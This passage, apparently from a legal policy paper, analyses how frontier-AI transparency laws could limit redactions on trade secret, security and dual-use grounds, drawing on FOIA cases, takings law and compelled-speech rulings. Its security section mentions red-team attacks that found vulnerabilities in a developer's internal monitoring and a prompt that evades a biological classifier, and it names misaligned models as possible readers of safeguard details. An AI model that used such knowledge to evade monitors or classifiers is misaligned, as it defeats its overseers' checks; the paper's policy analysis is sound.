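The Supreme Court dropped the requirement of substantial competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a dispute over retailers' data held by the Department of Agriculture. The Court reasoned that "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress passed FOIA, and that its ordinary meaning did not require competitive harm. Information now qualifies at least where its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three, would also have required that release cause "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests, according to Attorney at Law Magazine's *Supreme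 Court Abandons FOIA Test*. Under the majority's test, the developer wins by showing that it keeps the method private and received the government's assurance of privacy.

Several courts have since held that a company cannot call information confidential if the agency had given advance notice that it would publish it. A transparency law gives that kind of notice for every topic it requires companies to cover. The redaction clause partly withdraws the notice by letting companies remove trade secrets, which makes the definition of "trade secret" more important.

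Congress had meanwhile brought back a form of harm test in 2016, when it amended FOIA to require foreseeable harm before an agency withholds a record. The leading appellate decision on how this requirement applies to business information is the Second Circuit's *Seife v. FDA* (2022). The case closely resembles the pathogen test because it involved test procedures for a product whose approval had divided experts.

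Charles Seife, a science writer, requested records about Exondys 51, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration had unanimously recommended against approving it because of deficiencies in the clinical studies, which tested the same twelve patients. A senior official overruled them. The agency released about 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the study reports, arguing that disclosure harms a company simply by ending confidentiality. The Second Circuit rejected this argument because it would have made the 2016 amendment meaningless. The court held that an agency can withhold such information only if disclosure would foreseeably harm the company's commercial or financial interests.

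The company met that standard easily. Its chief of staff, who was neither a scientist nor a doctor, declared that competitors could use the information to design their own studies and take shortcuts in research. One of Seife's own experts had conceded that the study results had a "small incremental value to competitors", which the court counted as evidence of harm. The court did not require the company to quantify its loss, and it noted that FOIA has no exception for cases where disclosure would serve public health. By this reasoning, the developer of the pathogen test would almost certainly keep its method secret, because six weeks of saved work is more than a small incremental value.

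| Test | What justifies withholding | Result for the new safety test |
|---|---|---|
| *National Parks* (1974), for information companies must submit | Substantial competitive harm, or harm to the government's supply of information | Depends on evidence of a large loss |
| *Public Citizen* (1983), for trade secrets only | A direct link to making the product | Probably no protection, unless the test forms part of training |
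| *Critical Mass* (1992), for information companies volunteer | The company does not customarily publish it | Secret |
| *Argus Leader* (2019) | The owner keeps it private, at least where the government has assured privacy | Secret |
| *Seife* (2022), as an added condition | Foreseeable commercial or financial harm, even if small | Secret |
| General trade secret law | Secrecy, value from secrecy and reasonable protection | Probably secret |

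The result under these tests depends on how much harm a company must show and on the information's link to production, but not on how badly readers need the information. A drafter who copied any of the tests would have a rule for measuring the company's loss from disclosure but no rule for measuring the public's loss when information is withheld.

### Narrowing the definition or requiring harm

A legislature could write the *Public Citizen* definition into its AI law. This would keep a model's test results and capabilities out of the trade secret ground, much as the airbag decision did for airbag performance. But the definition's link to production would give companies a reason to build safety tests into training and then claim both as secrets. A better version would drop that link and define the ground by topic, covering how a company builds a model but not what the model can do or how well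 its safeguards work.

The definition should also specify whose secrets count. The state laws mention only the developer's own. Martinez, in an article for the *American University Business Law Review*, notes that a company might still redact a supplier's secret by arguing that another federal or state law requires the redaction. It is unclear how much redaction that argument would support. If the definition expressly included secrets that others have licensed to the developer, under the same limits as its own, developers would not need to read the ground for legally required redactions so broadly.

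Companies might ask for "confidential business information" to be added to the list, but drafters should be wary of this. A court could read those words as the Supreme Court read "confidential" in *Argus Leader*, and a company could then justify withholding information largely by showing that it usually keeps it secret. The meaning of "commercial" has also proved unpredictable, including for compliance programmes, which are quite similar to safety frameworks. The Department of Justice guide cites a 2018 ruling that a description of a company's regulatory compliance programme was commercial, and a 2021 ruling that Volkswagen's was not.

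A drafter can add a harm test to any definition, but has to choose how much harm to require. Courts have used different standards, including "substantial" harm in *National Parks*, "genuine" harm in Breyer's opinion, and the low standard in *Seife*. A standard as low as *Seife*'s would change few outcomes, because almost any technical detail has some value to a competitor. Requiring "substantial competitive harm" would change more, and a legislature that wants that test should put those words in the statute. The Supreme Court discarded the *National Parks* test largely because judges had created it without support in the text of the Act.

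### Listing what is always or never secret

Lists avoid arguments over definitions by naming particular kinds of information. Hattingh suggests that a law could always exempt model weights and always require the descriptions of safety-testing techniques that readers need to judge whether those techniques are adequate. A drafter could find other candidates in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the working group report that preceded SB 53. It lists data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before deployment and effects after release as areas where the public lacks information. These areas are too broad to put in a statute as they stand, since "security practices" includes details that would help a thief, but a drafter could use them as a starting point for more specific items.

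Some older laws treat health and safety information differently from other business secrets. Hattingh cites a provision of California's Public Resources Code that exempts certain "health and safety data" from trade secrecy. Pennsylvania's rules on oil and other storage tanks can require disclosure of information about public health, safety or the environment even if it is a trade secret. A proposed federal AI liability law would go further. To get its protection from lawsuits, developers would have to publish information about their products, and they could redact trade secrets only if these were "unrelated to the safety of the artificial intelligence product".

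That wording would force the developer to publish the pathogen test, but it would also cover much more, because nearly everything about a frontier model bears on its safety, including how the company trained it and arguably the weights. A carve-out for safety information works better for a storage tank, where it is easier to separate the contents and the risk of a leak from the owner's commercial methods. For AI, a short list of specific items would be safer, such as which dangerous capabilities the company tested for and whether the model reached the company's own thresholds.

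Any list becomes outdated. Hattingh argues that nobody can specify in advance exactly which information will prove critical to safety. A list written before companies began using models heavily in their own research, for example, might have left out that internal use.

### An override for information about catastrophic risk

Hattingh's main proposal addresses this with a principle, a public-interest override. A developer could not redact information as a trade secret if disclosure was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about the nature and extent of a model's catastrophic risks, or about the developer's protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating them. The developer could still redact the same information on another ground, such as public safety. Hattingh proposed the clause for four state bills in 2025, but none of the three enacted laws includes it.

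At first the developer would apply the override to its own document. Hattingh expects it to matter only where the developer concludes that readers need the secret, finds no other way to inform them, and has no other ground for redaction. For the pathogen test, the override would probably require publishing the premise of the method but not its code or its full set of questions. The developer might avoid publishing even the premise by running an established test alongside the new one and reporting both results, since readers could then judge the risk from the test they understand.

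This makes the override more precise than a carve-out for everything related to safety, and it is the only option here that weighs what readers need. But Hattingh accepts that a developer would keep considerable freedom over what to put in the document and how to phrase it, so a company could avoid the override by leaving the test out. A developer that alone decides what the public needs will also tend to decide in its own favour, so Hattingh pairs the override with a procedure for the state to contest redactions. Hattingh still thinks the override is worth enacting early, and even by itself, partly because companies that come to expect secrecy would have a stronger claim under the Constitution's Takings Clause if a later law removed that secrecy.

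### Copying and unpredictability

Developers have a serious objection to disclosure when a rival needs only the basic idea of a method to copy it. xAI argued in its own case that disclosure would give competitors a roadmap for reverse-engineering models, according to Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law*. The usual compromise is to publish a summary and keep the details secret, which Charnock and colleagues recommend for most sensitive information about internal models. This compromise fails for the pathogen test because even a summary gives away the secret. A company that expects publication to erase its advantage may also spend less on inventing better tests.

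Still, copying a safety test differs from copying a training method, because the public benefits each time a rival adopts a faster and better way of detecting dangerous capabilities, even though the inventor loses its lead. This weakens the case for permanent secrecy, but the worry about investment remains.

Delayed publication is a more promising compromise. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give auditors and regulators information about a model's family first and publish it after a short delay. A law could treat new test methods similarly, letting the developer withhold the premise for perhaps six months if an auditor or regulator reads the full description immediately. The developer would still have to publish the test result right away, since a rival cannot copy a method from its result alone. Until the premise was published, readers would have to take the result partly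 on trust, and that could be most of the period in which the model matters.

Companies can also object that an override is hard to predict. A developer must decide what to redact before it releases a model, and a regulator may later disagree about what was necessary to inform the public. xAI made a related complaint about AB 2013, arguing that its undefined terms and open-ended list of topics left companies unsure what full compliance required. PPC Land reports that Judge Bernal was not persuaded on the record before him and noted that a list can give fair warning without being exhaustive.

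The objection has some force, but the present clause is no more predictable, because its terms are undefined. Companies can tolerate that uncertainty because they interpret the terms themselves, whereas under an override the state could rule against them. A legislature could reduce the risk by listing the clearest cases on both sides and reserving the override for cases not listed. It could also exempt a developer from penalties for a reasonable mistake if the developer publishes the passage after the state rejects its claim.

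## What the Constitution allows a disclosure law to compel

A state that narrows the trade secret ground will make some companies publish real trade secrets, and two parts of the US Constitution limit its power to do so. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. The First Amendment restricts laws that force people or companies to speak. xAI has raised both in its challenge to California's training-data law, AB 2013. The case is now before a federal appeals court.

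### Why a promise of secrecy matters

The leading case on takings is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Pesticide makers had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register a product for sale. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its health, safety and environmental data. It sued over provisions that let the agency publish such data and use it to assess competitors' applications.

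The Court held that a trade secret is property under the Takings Clause if state law treats it as property, as Missouri law did. The owner's right is mainly to exclude others from the data, so publishing the data destroys that right even if the owner can still use the data.

Courts decide whether a regulation is a taking by looking at the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and how far it interferes with the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations". The Court decided Monsanto's case on expectations alone. A company's hope of secrecy does not by itself make an expectation reasonable, so the justices looked at what the law provided when Monsanto submitted each batch of data. Congress had changed the law twice, so the result depended on the date of submission.

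| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided at the time | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise of secrecy, and no express power to publish | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The company could mark its trade secrets, and the agency could not publish them | Yes, so the government would owe compensation |
| From October 1, 1978 | The agency could publish health and safety data even if it was a trade secret | No |

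In the last period, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for a registration. The first period is more debatable. A general criminal statute already punished officials who leaked trade secrets, but the majority did not regard it as a promise to companies and reasoned that a heavily regulated industry should have foreseen that the government might come to favour disclosure. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on this point, arguing that a criminal penalty gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 law did.

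Even for the middle period, the Court did not forbid publication. It threw out the lower court's injunction because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards. The statute survived and the dispute became one about payment, although Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of the law.

The 1972 law also shows the risk of leaving "trade secrets" undefined, as the three state AI laws do. The EPA thought the term covered mainly formulas and manufacturing processes. Companies sued and persuaded several courts that it also covered health and safety data, which stopped the agency from publishing much of the evidence behind its decisions. Congress corrected this in 1978, but it could not cancel the earlier promise without compensating the companies.

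### An expectation without a promise

Tobacco companies defeated a Massachusetts disclosure law even though the state had not promised them confidentiality. The 1996 law required them to list the additives in each brand in descending order of quantity. The state could publish a list if there was a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that publication "could reduce risks to public health" and the attorney general advised that it would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies challenged the law before handing anything over, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit ruled for them in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002).

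Two of the three judges found a taking, for different reasons. Judge Juan Torruella held that the companies could reasonably expect their recipes to stay secret because Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets and other disclosure laws had not made full recipes public. Federal law required only a combined list of ingredients for the whole industry. Texas collected lists for each brand but kept trade secrets confidential. Food labels could say "spices" or "flavoring" without naming the specific ingredients.

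Torruella then weighed the other two factors. Companies had tried and failed to copy each other's products by chemical analysis, and a published list would have made copying much easier. Some of the brands were worth billions of dollars. The state had to show only that publication "could" help, which Torruella considered far too little to justify this loss. He suggested that Massachusetts could instead collect the lists in confidence, as Texas did, or publish the use of particular harmful substances, as Minnesota did. A full list might make the dangerous ingredients harder to notice among the harmless ones.

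Judge Bruce Selya thought this weighing unnecessary. He read *Monsanto* to mean that once a company reasonably expects secrecy, the state must pay for publishing the secret, however good its reasons. In *The Marlboro Man's Secret Versus the Public Health*, Tang (2001) had already criticised earlier rulings in the same litigation for departing from *Monsanto* on what a company can reasonably expect.

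The decision has limited authority over frontier AI laws. It binds federal courts only in four New England states and Puerto Rico, and no single line of reasoning had majority support. The injunction also survived partly because Massachusetts never argued that the companies should have sought compensation instead.

Torruella's reasoning is still a useful guide to what a sceptical judge will look for. Hattingh's proposed public-interest override would do better than the Massachusetts law, since it covers only what is "necessary" to inform the public. A short list of required facts, such as whether a model crossed the developer's own danger threshold, resembles Minnesota's approach. A confidential tier helps regulators, but it could weaken the state's case in court. A developer could cite it, as Torruella cited Texas, to argue that the state can protect the public without publishing anything.

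### Whether exemptions today block stricter laws later

Hattingh's case for enacting an override early depends on this idea of reasonable expectations. If the first AI laws let developers withhold any trade secret, however important to safety, courts may find it reasonable for developers to expect that treatment to continue. Bommasani and colleagues argue more broadly, drawing on the history of the internet, that early governance choices can lock in later ones.

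*Philip Morris* supports the argument because Torruella used the confidentiality that Texas gave companies as evidence of what they could expect in Massachusetts. By the same logic, a developer could cite the exemptions in California, New York and Illinois against a fourth state that wrote a narrower exemption.

*Monsanto* supports the opposite conclusion. Congress could apply its 1978 rules to data submitted afterwards without paying the companies, because they had notice of the rules. Frontier developers write a new transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, so a stricter law would soon cover most of the important models, even if it did not affect old redactions. The AI industry is also under intense public scrutiny, which the *Monsanto* majority treated as a reason for companies to expect new rules.

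Selya's opinion raises another difficulty for Hattingh. If ordinary trade secret law already gives a company a reasonable expectation before it submits anything, today's exemptions add little to a claim the company would have anyway. Passing a strict law early would not make it safe either, because Torruella rejected the idea that a disclosure law becomes constitutional after being in force for years.

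The risk therefore seems greatest for documents that companies file while an explicit promise is in force. The confidential summaries of risks from internal use come closest to the data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, because all three states exempt them from public-records requests. If a legislature later decided to publish old summaries that contained a developer's trade secrets, the developer would have a serious claim for compensation. The developer would have a weaker claim over a redacted public report, because permission to withhold information is not clearly a promise that the company may withhold it forever.

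### How a drafter can reduce the risk

The easiest precaution is to say in the statute that protection is conditional. A clause might read: "Permission to withhold information under this Act is not a promise of continued confidentiality, and the legislature may later require its publication." Under *Monsanto*, a company that files a document after reading this clause would struggle to claim it expected permanent secrecy.

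The clause would help less against a company that sues before complying, as the tobacco companies did. Massachusetts had warned them in the law itself that it might publish their lists, but Torruella held that a state cannot remove a property right simply by announcing that it will. Conditional confidentiality may also make companies' filings less candid. A drafter could reduce this effect by promising secrecy for a fixed period, after which the state may publish.

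A law can also make disclosure a condition of receiving a benefit. Monsanto received a registration, and the wider scheme gave companies ten years of exclusive use of data on new active ingredients. Hattingh suggests that an AI law could offer a registration, protection from some lawsuits or, arguably, access to a market. Market access is the weakest of these, because Torruella held that permission to sell a legal product was not the kind of benefit that could justify the loss of a secret. Protection from lawsuits is a stronger option, since a developer has no existing right to it, but the public would give up some of its legal remedies in exchange for the information.

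The most direct answer is compensation. The Constitution lets a government take property if it pays for it, so a state could create a procedure for developers to claim the value of any secret it makes them publish. But a new training method might be worth billions of dollars to a rival, and a state facing such a bill would probably choose not to require publication.

The pesticide law had a cheaper arrangement for some data, under which a later applicant who relied on a competitor's tests had to offer to pay for them, with binding arbitration if the two could not agree. An AI law could similarly require rivals who use a safety test to pay its inventor if the law made the inventor disclose the method. This would partly answer the complaint that disclosure discourages investment in better tests. But it would be harder to run than the pesticide scheme, because a pesticide company had to identify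 in its application the data it relied on, while an AI developer could copy a test without telling anyone.

### Facts, opinions and compelled speech

A law can survive a takings challenge and still violate the First Amendment. Whether it does depends largely on which of three tests a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, which states usually fail, the law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts apply to many rules on commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary.

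The most lenient test comes from the Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe other costs of the lawsuit. The Court held that Ohio could require him to include that information. Under *Zauderer*, a state may compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts have disagreed about how far this test extends beyond misleading advertising.

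*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows that a transparency law can compel more than commercial speech and so face strict scrutiny. California required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated hate speech, disinformation and similar categories. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these reports would make companies express views on politically contested questions, and that such speech was not commercial. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting requirements were probably unconstitutional because the state could have pursued transparency with narrower ones.

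A developer could make a similar argument about catastrophic risk, a category that the state has defined and whose seriousness people dispute. The state would have a good answer where the law requires the developer to report what it did with its own product. Whether a model passed a virology test is a fact, even if people disagree about what the score means. The developer's argument is stronger where the law requires it to judge how dangerous its technology is. Hattingh likewise suggests that a state can meet compelled speech objections by requiring factual, non-ideological commercial information that reasonably relates to safety. A drafter should therefore require companies to disclose tests, results, thresholds and actions, but not their wider opinions about AI risk.

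### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

AB 2013 tests both limits more severely than the frontier AI laws do because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, it has no exception for trade secrets. Developers must publish a summary covering 12 topics, including the sources and size of their datasets and how they cleaned the data. The law covers systems released since January 2022, so some companies must describe data they collected before it existed. Those companies have a better argument about expectations than they would under a law limited to future models.

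xAI sued on December 29, 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law. It claimed an uncompensated taking, compelled speech and unconstitutional vagueness. The next day it published a limited summary that it said revealed no secrets. California argued that xAI had no standing to sue, but PPC Land reports that Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed, since xAI plainly did not want to disclose more and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

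In March 2026, Bernal refused to block the law on the basis of the takings claim because xAI had described its secrets only vaguely. His ruling therefore does not settle what an AI developer can reasonably expect to keep private. On the vagueness claim, he noted that xAI used the word "dataset", which it had called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use. But he declined to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test, explaining in the passage of his order published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, that courts had seldom used it outside misleading advertising. Under intermediate scrutiny, he rejected xAI's argument that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but left open whether the law demanded more than necessary.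 MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which falls short of the likelihood of success required for an injunction.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported that the company called the decision "flawed from top to bottom". xAI wants strict scrutiny and argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. California answered that the law requires "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). At the hearing on November 18, according to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The law remains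 in force while the appeal is pending, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it is over. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional claims could remain unsettled after the court rules.

A victory for California would only partly help the frontier AI laws, because the state defends AB 2013 as product information for customers. A report on catastrophic risk also serves people who may never use the model, and an unreleased model that a company uses internally has no customers. A state that required companies to publish summaries of such internal use would have trouble calling them commercial speech, and the requirement might face strict scrutiny.

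Sending that material to a regulator may be safer. Bernal distinguished a duty to inform the public directly from a duty to report to the government, and he applied the presumption of strict scrutiny to the duty to inform the public. But the reports in *X Corp.* also went to a government official, so a confidential filing should still consist of facts about the model and what the company did with it.

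## Defining the security and dual-use grounds

The security grounds deserve stronger protection than the trade secret ground because publishing some details of a pathogen test or an unpatched server could injure people who have nothing to do with the company, and no payment would undo that. When a trade secret is published, the company loses money, and the state can in principle compensate it. But the security grounds are also harder for outsiders to dispute, so companies could easily use them to withhold passages that are merely embarrassing.

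Three of the five grounds in the state laws concern security: the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. "Public safety" has to cover at least two problems. Some safeguards become less effective once people know how they work, and some knowledge could help a person cause mass harm regardless of a company's safeguards. A drafter should name these problems separately because they affect different parts of a report and require different experts.

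### Four interests and who can judge them

The developer's own cybersecurity, the most familiar of the four grounds, covers the parts of a framework that describe how the company protects its model weights and internal systems. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot tell whether leading developers use basic protections such as access controls, detection of insider threats, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted during processing. Confirming that a company uses access controls would help a thief very little, and far less than a list of the employees who have access. Any competent security auditor can tell these two kinds of disclosure apart, and companies already hire such auditors for ordinary software.

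Safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour need separate treatment. Charnock and colleagues distinguish them from alignment practices, which shape the model's own behaviour. A company can generally say that it trained a model to follow a written set of principles without revealing a specific weakness, but describing its classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) or its monitoring of models used internally could reveal one. Charnock and colleagues include misaligned models among the possible readers of such a description.

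People who have tried to defeat a safeguard are the best judges of whether publishing a detail about it would make evasion easier. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. British and American government testers have done similar work on non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. A company's own view is less reliable, because a failed stress test may also show that its safeguards are inadequate, which gives it a reason to withhold the result. A drafter can address this by treating the failure of a safeguard separately from the method that defeated it.

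Dual-use knowledge has beneficial and harmful applications. In a safety report, it appears mainly in the test questions and their answers, transcripts of what the model told the tester, and any account of which difficult step the model made easier. A developer knows what its model can do, but may know less about what a would-be attacker lacks. Biologists and chemists with experience of weapons risks can judge that better.

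National security is the only one of the four interests that a company cannot competently judge alone, because it depends on intelligence and foreign policy that the company does not see. The federal rules on classified information reflect this and, as written, are much stricter than the state AI laws.

### What Exemption 1 requires and what courts accept

The statute limits FOIA's Exemption 1 to information that is "in fact properly classified" (quoted in the Department of Justice's *Exemption 1*). *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) lists the requirements for classification under the executive order in force since 2009. An official with classification authority must have classified the information, and the federal government must own, produce or control it. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons of mass destruction or infrastructure vulnerabilities. The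 official must also expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

A developer's report on its own model would usually fail these conditions, because no official has classified it and the government does not control it. The state laws thus let a private company invoke national security where a federal agency relying on Exemption 1 could not. If the government has classified something in the report, such as the details of a joint test, the separate ground for complying with federal law already covers it. The national security ground is therefore needed only for unclassified facts that officials have good reason to want withheld. A drafter could limit it to those facts by requiring a written request from a named federal agency, and could let the company withhold the passage for perhaps 30 days while it seeks that request.

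Strict conditions achieve little if courts do not enforce them. Congress told judges to decide Exemption 1 disputes afresh, but in practice they accept an agency's explanation if it appears "logical" or "plausible". Perlin scored the government's submissions in 106 claims decided after 2009 to test how much their quality matters. Courts upheld 76% of the claims with clearly inadequate submissions (16 of 21) and 85% of those with clearly adequate ones (35 of 41). The difference was not statistically significant, though with so few cases the study could have missed a real effect. A court that accepts a poor explanation may also still reach the right result. But if courts enforced a rule that claims need specific reasons, the gap should be larger.

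Perlin also gives an example of what independent review of withheld documents can reveal. In 1981 the *Washington Post* asked the Defense Department for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Seven years into the lawsuit, a court-appointed expert examined a sample of the withheld documents and raised doubts about several of them. The department then reviewed the documents again and released many, including the text of an Associated Press news story. Nothing in the department's sworn statements or index had indicated to the court that it was withholding published journalism.

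Judges defer to the government's security claims under FOIA for two reasons, and both are weaker when a company is withholding the information. First, the Constitution gives the president responsibility for national security, which has no bearing on a private firm's redactions. Second, agencies have expertise. Perlin accepts that they know more than judges but argues that they are not neutral, because officials responsible for security tend to be overcautious about disclosure. A frontier developer has expertise too, but also a commercial interest in how dangerous its product looks. An AI law should state that a developer's security claims get no special deference, or courts may defer to them as they do to agencies' claims.

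### Danger to life under Exemption 7(F)

FOIA's Exemption 7(F) is a closer model for the public safety ground. It covers law enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or physical safety of any individual". The exemption originally protected only law enforcement personnel, but Congress extended it in 1986 to anyone whom disclosure might endanger. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 7(F)* lists rulings that apply it to technical information as well as to people's identities. Agencies have withheld maps of the areas that would flood if someone attacked a dam, videos of ballistics tests, and an FBI laboratory's description of a homemade machine gun.

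The leading case on its breadth is the D.C. Circuit's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2015). After the 2005 bombings of London's transport system, the department wrote a protocol for shutting down mobile phone networks in an emergency. It withheld all but one explanatory sentence, some headings and the title of an appendix. The trial judge ordered disclosure because the department had not identified whom disclosure would endanger. The appeals court reversed, holding that "any individual" includes people who cannot be identified in advance, such as those near an unexploded bomb. It followed *Milner v. Navy*, in which the Supreme Court had told judges to stick to the wording of FOIA's exemptions.

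Another appeals court had taken a narrower view in *ACLU v. Department of Defense* (2008). The government wanted to withhold 21 photographs of soldiers abusing detainees, arguing that release would endanger troops and civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan. The court held that the danger to any one person was speculative because the group was so large. The Supreme Court later set the decision aside because Congress had passed a statute on such photographs.

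For catastrophic risk, the D.C. Circuit's rule is better because it doesn't require identifiable victims. An engineered pathogen could endanger everyone, and a law that required named victims would reject the most serious claims first. But the department won partly because its sworn statement explained how the harm would happen. Someone who learned the verification steps could impersonate an official, stop the shutdown and use the network to set off a bomb. A drafter who doesn't require identifiable victims should require a similar explanation, since otherwise nothing limits the claim.

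Courts have sometimes rejected claims about the cost of law enforcement and about "staffing patterns" where the agency did not connect disclosure to anyone's safety. In the ballistics case, the judge at first found the FBI's reasons too general and accepted them only after the agency supplied more detail. The FBI was still allowed to withhold its videos, so requiring more detail did not defeat a valid claim.

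Courts applying Exemption 7(F) do not weigh the danger of disclosure against the public's need for the information. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that Congress had already done so when it wrote the exemption. A drafter may not want to copy this approach, because it would protect a slightly dangerous passage even if readers could not assess the model without it.

### When harmless facts add up

A company may want to withhold a passage that it concedes is harmless on its own, because a reader could combine it with other information. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. The classic case is the Supreme Court's *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which arose from a request for records of MKULTRA, a secret CIA research programme. The Court let the agency withhold the names of researchers who counted as intelligence sources, and also the names of their institutions, because an observer who knew the field could use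 the institution to identify the researcher. The Court applied a secrecy statute, but courts accept similar reasoning about classified records and dangers to life. One judge let the Secret Service withhold hotel rates and meal costs because a reader could have used them to estimate the number of agents on a trip.

In both cases the inference is short and anyone can follow it. But when an agency asserts that a fact might matter to some unknown person who holds some other unknown fact, nobody can disprove it. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, a 2005 Yale Law Journal note by David Pozen, found that federal agencies began to press the theory more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pozen accepted that the theory is basically valid but argued that agencies applied it in overbroad and unfalsifiable ways, and he wanted judges to examine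 such claims more closely. Similarly, Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, notes that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of how information works, but that people usually use it to argue for something.

Frontier developers could easily make mosaic claims. One report might give a model's score on a chemistry test, another might list the languages in which its safeguards are weaker, and a blog post might describe how its classifier works. Together, these could show a malicious user where the safeguards are weakest. A drafter should allow such claims but require the company to identify the other pieces and the conclusion a reader could draw from the combination. If that explanation is dangerous to publish, the company can give it to the regulator or auditor instead. The company should also have to choose the piece that matters least to readers when it decides what to withhold.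 Removing any necessary piece prevents the inference, so a company that could omit the list of languages has no reason to omit the score.

### The bird flu papers

Experts have had to decide how much dangerous biology to publish before. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans in flu research. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of mostly outside experts, to review them. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but remove the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

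The board reversed its recommendation after about three months. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay, partly because nobody had a practical way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and further evidence. Fouchier's new version made clearer that the virus was less deadly to ferrets than early accounts had suggested, and the board heard more about how the findings could help countries watch for dangerous mutations. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had been published by the end of June.

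The reversal shows how much the board's first judgement depended on facts that a second look could correct. It does not prove that the first recommendation was wrong, because six members still opposed publishing one of the papers after seeing everything, and the lack of known misuse so far is weak evidence about a rare event. The board got its second look because people outside the two teams had read the full text, whereas a redaction in a frontier developer's report gets no second look unless someone arranges it.

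Redaction also tends to do less damage to an AI safety report than to a scientific paper. Other scientists need a paper's methods to check and build on its findings, so removing them defeats much of the paper's purpose. Most readers of a safety report want to know how dangerous the model is and what the company did about it, and they can often learn that without the passages an attacker would want.

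### Tests to write into the clause

Under the test with the widest use, the company would have to describe a specific harm pathway, stating who could use the passage, what it would help them do and what harm would follow. "Disclosure could compromise public safety" would fail this test, while "The passage describes a prompt that still gets past our biological classifier" would pass. The company might give that second sentence only to an auditor until it had fixed the flaw. Perlin proposes that agencies also state how likely the harm is, since classification levels reflect only its severity. A company's numerical estimate would be little better than a guess, but choosing between "likely", "possible" and "remote" would commit it to a position that a reviewer could challenge.

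The clause should count only the risk that publication adds to what is already public. If a textbook describes a laboratory technique, cutting its name from a safety report protects nobody. A report can still add risk by collecting scattered public facts or by confirming which of several published methods works. The added risk also depends on whether the public can use the model. A high score on a virology test might help an attacker choose among public models, although many users could learn much the same by trying them. If nobody outside the company can use the model, the score is of little use to an attacker, except as a reason to steal the model.

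A third requirement is to publish results even where the company withholds the questions and transcripts behind them. A result can sometimes be dangerous in itself, because reporting that an unexpected approach succeeded may be enough to lead others to try it. The clause could let a company withhold such a result, but only if it shows a harm pathway for the result itself.

Finally, the clause should set a date for reviewing each redaction, and the right interval depends on the interest the redaction protects. A software vulnerability may stop mattering within weeks, once the company has fixed it. Details of a safeguard stay sensitive while the company uses that safeguard, possibly across several models. Knowledge of how to make a weapon may stay dangerous for decades, so review would often end in renewal.

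### What developers can publish about dangerous capabilities

Recent work on reporting standards suggests that these tests would leave much information public. *STREAM* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under this standard, developers would explain what an evaluation measures, how they ran it, how the model compared with a baseline and how the result affected their decisions. Readers need this information to judge whether an evaluation was rigorous, and hardly any of it would help someone build a weapon.

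For a biological evaluation, a drafter could divide the material like this:

| Part of the evaluation | Usually safe to publish | Withhold if the tests above are met |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The broad type of weapon and the attacker's assumed skill | The particular step that holds attackers back |
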